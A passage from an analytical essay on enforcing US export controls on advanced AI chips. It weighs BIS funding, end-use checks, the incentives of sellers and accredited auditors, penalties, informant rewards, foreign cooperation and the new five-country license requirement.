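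Customers' objections are stronger in some cases than in others. A Chinese company that wants licensed H200s is asking for an exception to a ban, and can decline if it finds the conditions too intrusive. A Spanish hospital that rents a few chips in Madrid isn't asking for an exception, and its patients have even less say. BIS could reasonably demand usage records from the company but only a name and address from the hospital.

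More intrusive inspections also don't guarantee that anyone will learn what the chips are used for. To tell whether the Xi'an institute was simulating an airliner or a missile, an inspector would need to see the shape it was testing and know enough engineering to recognize it. Even then, the institute could show the inspector an airliner simulation and simulate a missile the following week.

It is much easier to confirm who the customer is than what the chips are used for. If a Chinese cloud company rented licensed H200s to Northwestern Polytechnical, it would break the license conditions whatever the university ran on them. An auditor could find this out from a customer list and a bill without opening any of the university's files, unless the university had rented the chips in another company's name.

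## Who would do the checking, and who would bear the cost?

Someone has to compare the customer list with the bills, inspect the server racks and call the landlord. Sellers do most of the checking before a sale, and BIS does most of it afterwards. Sellers lose money when a check stops a sale, and BIS has few staff to carry out checks.

### What BIS can afford

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that $122 million went to enforcement and that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

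The administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027* (2026), the money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 57 staff for leads and prosecutions, 38 engineers, and 40 more export control officers, who inspect foreign buyers from posts abroad. Kessler put the enforcement part of the request at $301 million, while Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives about $255 million.

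Congress has not yet agreed to any of this. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports a 32 to 28 vote in May for a bill with the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million. A stopgap law funds the government through December 11, 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law holds most programs at 2026 levels.

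BIS may not receive even the money that Congress has approved. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, more than a tenth of BIS's budget at the time, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25 when BIS made its 2027 request, which would raise it to more than 65.

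These officers do most of BIS's end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. In BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers abroad did about 88%. If there were 12 of them all year, each did:

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks

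That is more than one every two working days, including travel between countries.

The 1,840 checks covered every kind of controlled good, and there is no public count of exported AI chips to compare them with. If every check had been of AI chips and officers had looked at 59 chips each time, they would have seen about 109,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported by November 2025. A random sample can reveal a lot about a whole data center, so which buildings the officers visit matters more than how many chips they examine.

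BIS has had trouble choosing which shipments to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS looked for goods on their way to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. One searched for transactions from a year earlier, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed didn't know about or didn't use BIS's own criteria for a high-risk shipment. The audit concerned Russia, not AI chips, and BIS may have improved since. But staff who choose which chip buyers to visit also have to find a few suspicious shipments among millions.

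More officers would therefore help less if BIS kept its old computer systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the request, asks for both more officers and better technology. BIS would also have to absorb the new staff. The request would fund 1,077 positions, up from 585 in fiscal 2024, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

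### Inspectors, sellers or auditors

The government could hire more inspectors, put more duties on sellers, or let independent auditors do some of the work. Avellar and Grunewald favor methods in which private companies work alongside BIS, because they don't expect even $450 million to close the agency's resource gap. They refer to Aarne and Grunewald's separate proposal for accredited auditors, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. No accreditation system exists yet, so the last column of this table depends on how BIS would design one.

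| | Government inspectors | Sellers | Accredited auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Sellers, and their customers through higher prices | Probably the exporter or the data center |
| Who answers for a missed diversion, besides the diverter? | Nobody, in most cases | The seller, if it had knowledge | The auditor could lose its accreditation, and could face charges if it knowingly helped |
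| What does the checker gain or lose? | It has no stake in the sale, but has little time and answers to politicians | It loses the sale if it finds a problem | It may lose the client if it finds a problem |

**Inspectors** can read export filings from the whole chain and start a criminal investigation, and no private company can do either. The biggest item in the budget request is $151.9 million for the 290 agents and 40 officers, or about $460,000 per post. At last year's pace, 40 more officers could do about 5,400 more checks a year, nearly three times the present total.

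Inspectors who are independent of sellers can still be subject to political pressure. The administration suspended the Affiliates Rule as a concession to China, and Jack Burnham urged it in CyberScoop not to trade away smuggling prosecutions in the same way.

**Sellers** already talk to the buyer and can refuse to ship, so having them do the checks would require few new officials. But they may accept a doubtful answer. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON, the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case, lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America" and that servers help startups raise money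 for buildings.

That can be true, because an honest startup may well order servers before its building is ready. But a company that profits from the sale then has to decide whether the plan is believable.

BIS can give sellers a reason not to remain ignorant, as it did in the remote access rule. It could go further and hold them liable for every diversion, even those they didn't know about. Sellers would then investigate harder, but they would also have reason to drop small foreign customers, who bring in little money and are expensive to check.

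**Auditors** could add staff without a vote in Congress and specialize in data centers. But someone has to choose and pay them, and if the exporter does, an auditor who reports missing servers may not be hired again.

BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common pool of industry fees, and repeating some of their inspections. Suppose it repeated 5% of them. An auditor who falsified ten reports would then have this chance of being caught at least once, if every repeat inspection exposed the lie:

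1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

That might be enough to deter a firm whose whole business depends on its accreditation, but it would do much less to deter a firm set up to approve one large fraud. BIS would therefore also have to be careful about whom it accredits.

BIS would also have to decide whether a clean audit protects the seller. If it does, sellers have a reason to pay for audits, but also to look for the least thorough auditor. If it doesn't, some will see an audit as an expense that only creates evidence against them. As a compromise, BIS could protect a seller only when it had picked the auditor itself.

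Audits would cost small buyers more relative to the size of their orders. A hypothetical $100,000 audit would add 0.1% to the $100 million that Indosat paid for its racks in Jakarta, but 5% to a $2 million order.

### Bigger fines and slow cases

BIS investigations led to about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year, Mondaq reports. The 2025 penalties were about 2.7 times the $122 million enforcement budget, and the ratio would have been far lower in 2024.

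A few large companies paid most of the civil penalties. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in 2025. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid $252 million of the roughly $258 million that BIS imposed in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. If BIS judged its agents by the fines they brought in, they would have little reason to pursue a shell company like Janford Realtor, which may have no money left to pay a fine.

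For a company with assets, the possible fine is large. The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Take the reseller from the earlier example, who would gain $3 million by diverting $10 million worth of servers and would lose $20 million if caught, including a $1 million fine. If the fine rose to $20 million, the total loss would be $39 million, and lying would pay on average only if the chance of detection were below:

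$3 million ÷ $39 million ≈ 8%

Before, the break-even chance was 15%.

The law also gives the government only five years from a violation to bring a case. The Inspector General notes that a case generally takes four to five years from opening to closing. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases about exports to Russia and Belarus that it opened in the period under audit. If a diversion takes two years to discover, the time limit may expire before the case is ready. In February 2026 David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, encouraged Congress to double the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq. This would cost the government little, but companies would have to keep records and worry about old sales for longer.

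### Paying informants

Several people usually know about a diversion. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, they would have included the workers who repacked servers in unmarked boxes and those who handled the dummy servers. An informant can tell investigators which warehouse to visit before the evidence is gone, and doesn't need a foreign government's permission to do so.

*H.R. 8845* (2026), a spending bill that a U.S. House committee approved in May but that is not yet law, would let BIS use its funds for "awards of compensation to informers" under the export control law. The provision would permit payments without promising anyone a particular sum, so a warehouse worker who risks his job or his safety by informing couldn't know what he would get.

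Congress could promise informants a share of the fine instead. A tenth of the Applied Materials penalty would be $25 million, enough to tempt a well-paid executive. But investigators might collect nothing from an empty shell company, so a scheme meant to catch smugglers would need a minimum payment from public funds. It would also need people to read the tips, because Kessler's investigators already have more leads than they can follow, and rewards would attract false and trivial reports along with the good ones.

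### Why host governments matter

US officials have no right to enter a building in Johor without permission. Before an end-use check, BIS staff notify the foreign government, the company or both, and officers arrange the visit through the US embassy. Advance notice gives companies time to find their records, but a dishonest company could also use that time to put stickers on dummy equipment.

BIS rates a check "unverified" if the company refuses entry, or if the officer can't find the company or establish what happened to the goods. In the Inspector General's sample of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 94 (about 14%) were unverified, while officers found signs of a violation in only 38. BIS staff are supposed to nominate unverified buyers for a public list that warns exporters, but the audit found that they didn't always complete the follow-up. Being listed hurts a company that wants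 to keep buying American goods, but a front company that already has its chips can ignore it.

A host government can do much more. Its police can search a warehouse, its customs service can confirm whether a crate left the country, and its courts can force a company to produce records. BIS says recent trade agreements commit several countries to align their controls with American ones and coordinate enforcement.

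Singapore's experience suggests that the United States has not always been a good partner either. Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that the Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The Americans may have wanted to protect their own criminal investigations, and their side of the story is missing here. Still, a government has less reason to help the United States if it gets no help in return.

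Singapore reacted cautiously to the remote access rule. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying it, talking to affected companies, and discussing its scope with US authorities, including how to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies". They added that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with the country to break other countries' export controls. They neither endorsed the rule nor threatened to obstruct it. Singapore wants to keep its access to advanced chips, which gives Washington some leverage.

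Washington has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or Entity List designations, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These threats may persuade a government to raid a few warehouses, but they are less likely to make it share intelligence willingly.

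### A license for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Under this requirement, Company-1 could not have lawfully received its servers in Bangkok without an application to BIS. BIS could then have asked where Company-1 planned to run them and made an inspection a condition of approval.

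Under the location-based rule, someone still has to judge the buyer. A hospital and a front company in Kuala Lumpur both have to apply for a license, and licensing officers have to tell them apart, often from documents the applicants supply. The advantage is that an official with no stake in the sale now reviews those documents before the chips leave.

BIS handled about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each. The five-country requirement will add more, but Mondaq points out that the budget request focuses on enforcement and doesn't mention the licensing backlog.

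Smugglers can also change their route. In the Taiwanese case, most of the smuggled servers allegedly went through Indonesia, which the new requirement covers, but some went through Japan, which it doesn't. BIS can add countries as routes shift, but only after somebody notices the new route, and each addition burdens more honest buyers.

The exemption for American-owned recipients is large, and Stan says it requires monthly reports. It means local data centers in Singapore need licenses while Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't, which Garekar calls a two-tier environment.

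The case for exempting American companies is that BIS can more easily get their records, prosecutors can reach their managers, and Microsoft has far more to lose from a violation than it could gain by selling a few racks. But the exemption brings back the test of legal identity that the rule about place was supposed to replace. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies too, and a similar company that opened a small data center in Johor might qualify, although BIS would at least learn from the supplier's reports that the chips had gone there. American-owned data centers abroad still need a separate license to serve restricted companies, so the exemption doesn't let Amazon rent unlimited computing power to Chinese customers in Singapore.

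BIS treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differently. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the UAE require a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. Chips for the UAE had generally needed a license since October 2023, so the exception may matter more than the requirement. The exception follows a technology partnership that, according to BIS, lets the UAE invest in advanced American chips under "strong security conditions".

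A list of approved companies lets BIS check each buyer once, before its first order, instead of assuming that every company with an American parent is safe. Such a list works better in a country with a few very large buyers than in one with hundreds of small ones. Singapore's request for "trusted access" could lead to a similar list, but the local companies with the best government connections might get onto it first.

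### The wider disagreement

Supporters of stricter checks can point to how much the current ones missed. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million left for China in about three weeks. According to Engadget, Bloomberg found that companies in western China were building dozens of data centers with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and its sources say US officials now believe smugglers have delivered at least that many to China. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, says he never got "a straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving Chinese customers. Many data centers there rented computing power to Chinese customers, which explains some of the demand.

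This side's strongest argument is about cost. The administration wants to add $215 million to BIS's budget, which is less than a tenth of what Company-1 spent at Super Micro. But nobody knows how many diversions the extra money would prevent, and BIS's record of choosing targets gives some reason for doubt.

A second group worries that strict rules will drive customers to Huawei and alienate allies. BIS makes this argument in its annual report, where it calls the AI Diffusion Rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have "alienated American partners and allies". BIS was criticizing a previous administration, but several allied governments had objected to the rule. Local companies in Singapore have a similar grievance about the two-tier system there, since they have to wait for licenses while their American competitors buy freely.

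The evidence is mixed on whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's. Huawei is already the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, and Nvidia says Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle its chips because Huawei has made so much progress. But some of them pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for diverted Nvidia chips, which suggests that Nvidia's claim isn't entirely true. They may be paying extra only where they can't use Huawei's chips. In early December 2026, a switch to Huawei by buyers in Malaysia or Brazil was still only a prediction, because the license requirement there was barely two weeks old. The first signs of a switch would be orders for Huawei servers from data centers that had applied for a license and given up waiting.

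Others would allow more legal chip sales to China, which would leave less smuggling to police. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has lobbied for looser controls and helped persuade the administration to allow H200 sales. The best evidence for this view comes from 2025, when gray-market demand seemed to fall after the United States relaxed its restriction on the H20. Legal sales reduce the premium smugglers can charge, and the revenue goes to American companies instead of brokers.

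But legal sales reduce smuggling partly by supplying chips that smugglers would have supplied, and the sales BIS has approved exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of total smuggling. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much the United States gains by slowing Chinese AI, and this is the underlying disagreement between the two sides.

Selling more chips to China would reduce the checking needed only if the government also dropped the conditions BIS attached to the H200 or stopped enforcing them. Otherwise, someone would have to check, inside China, that buyers met those conditions.
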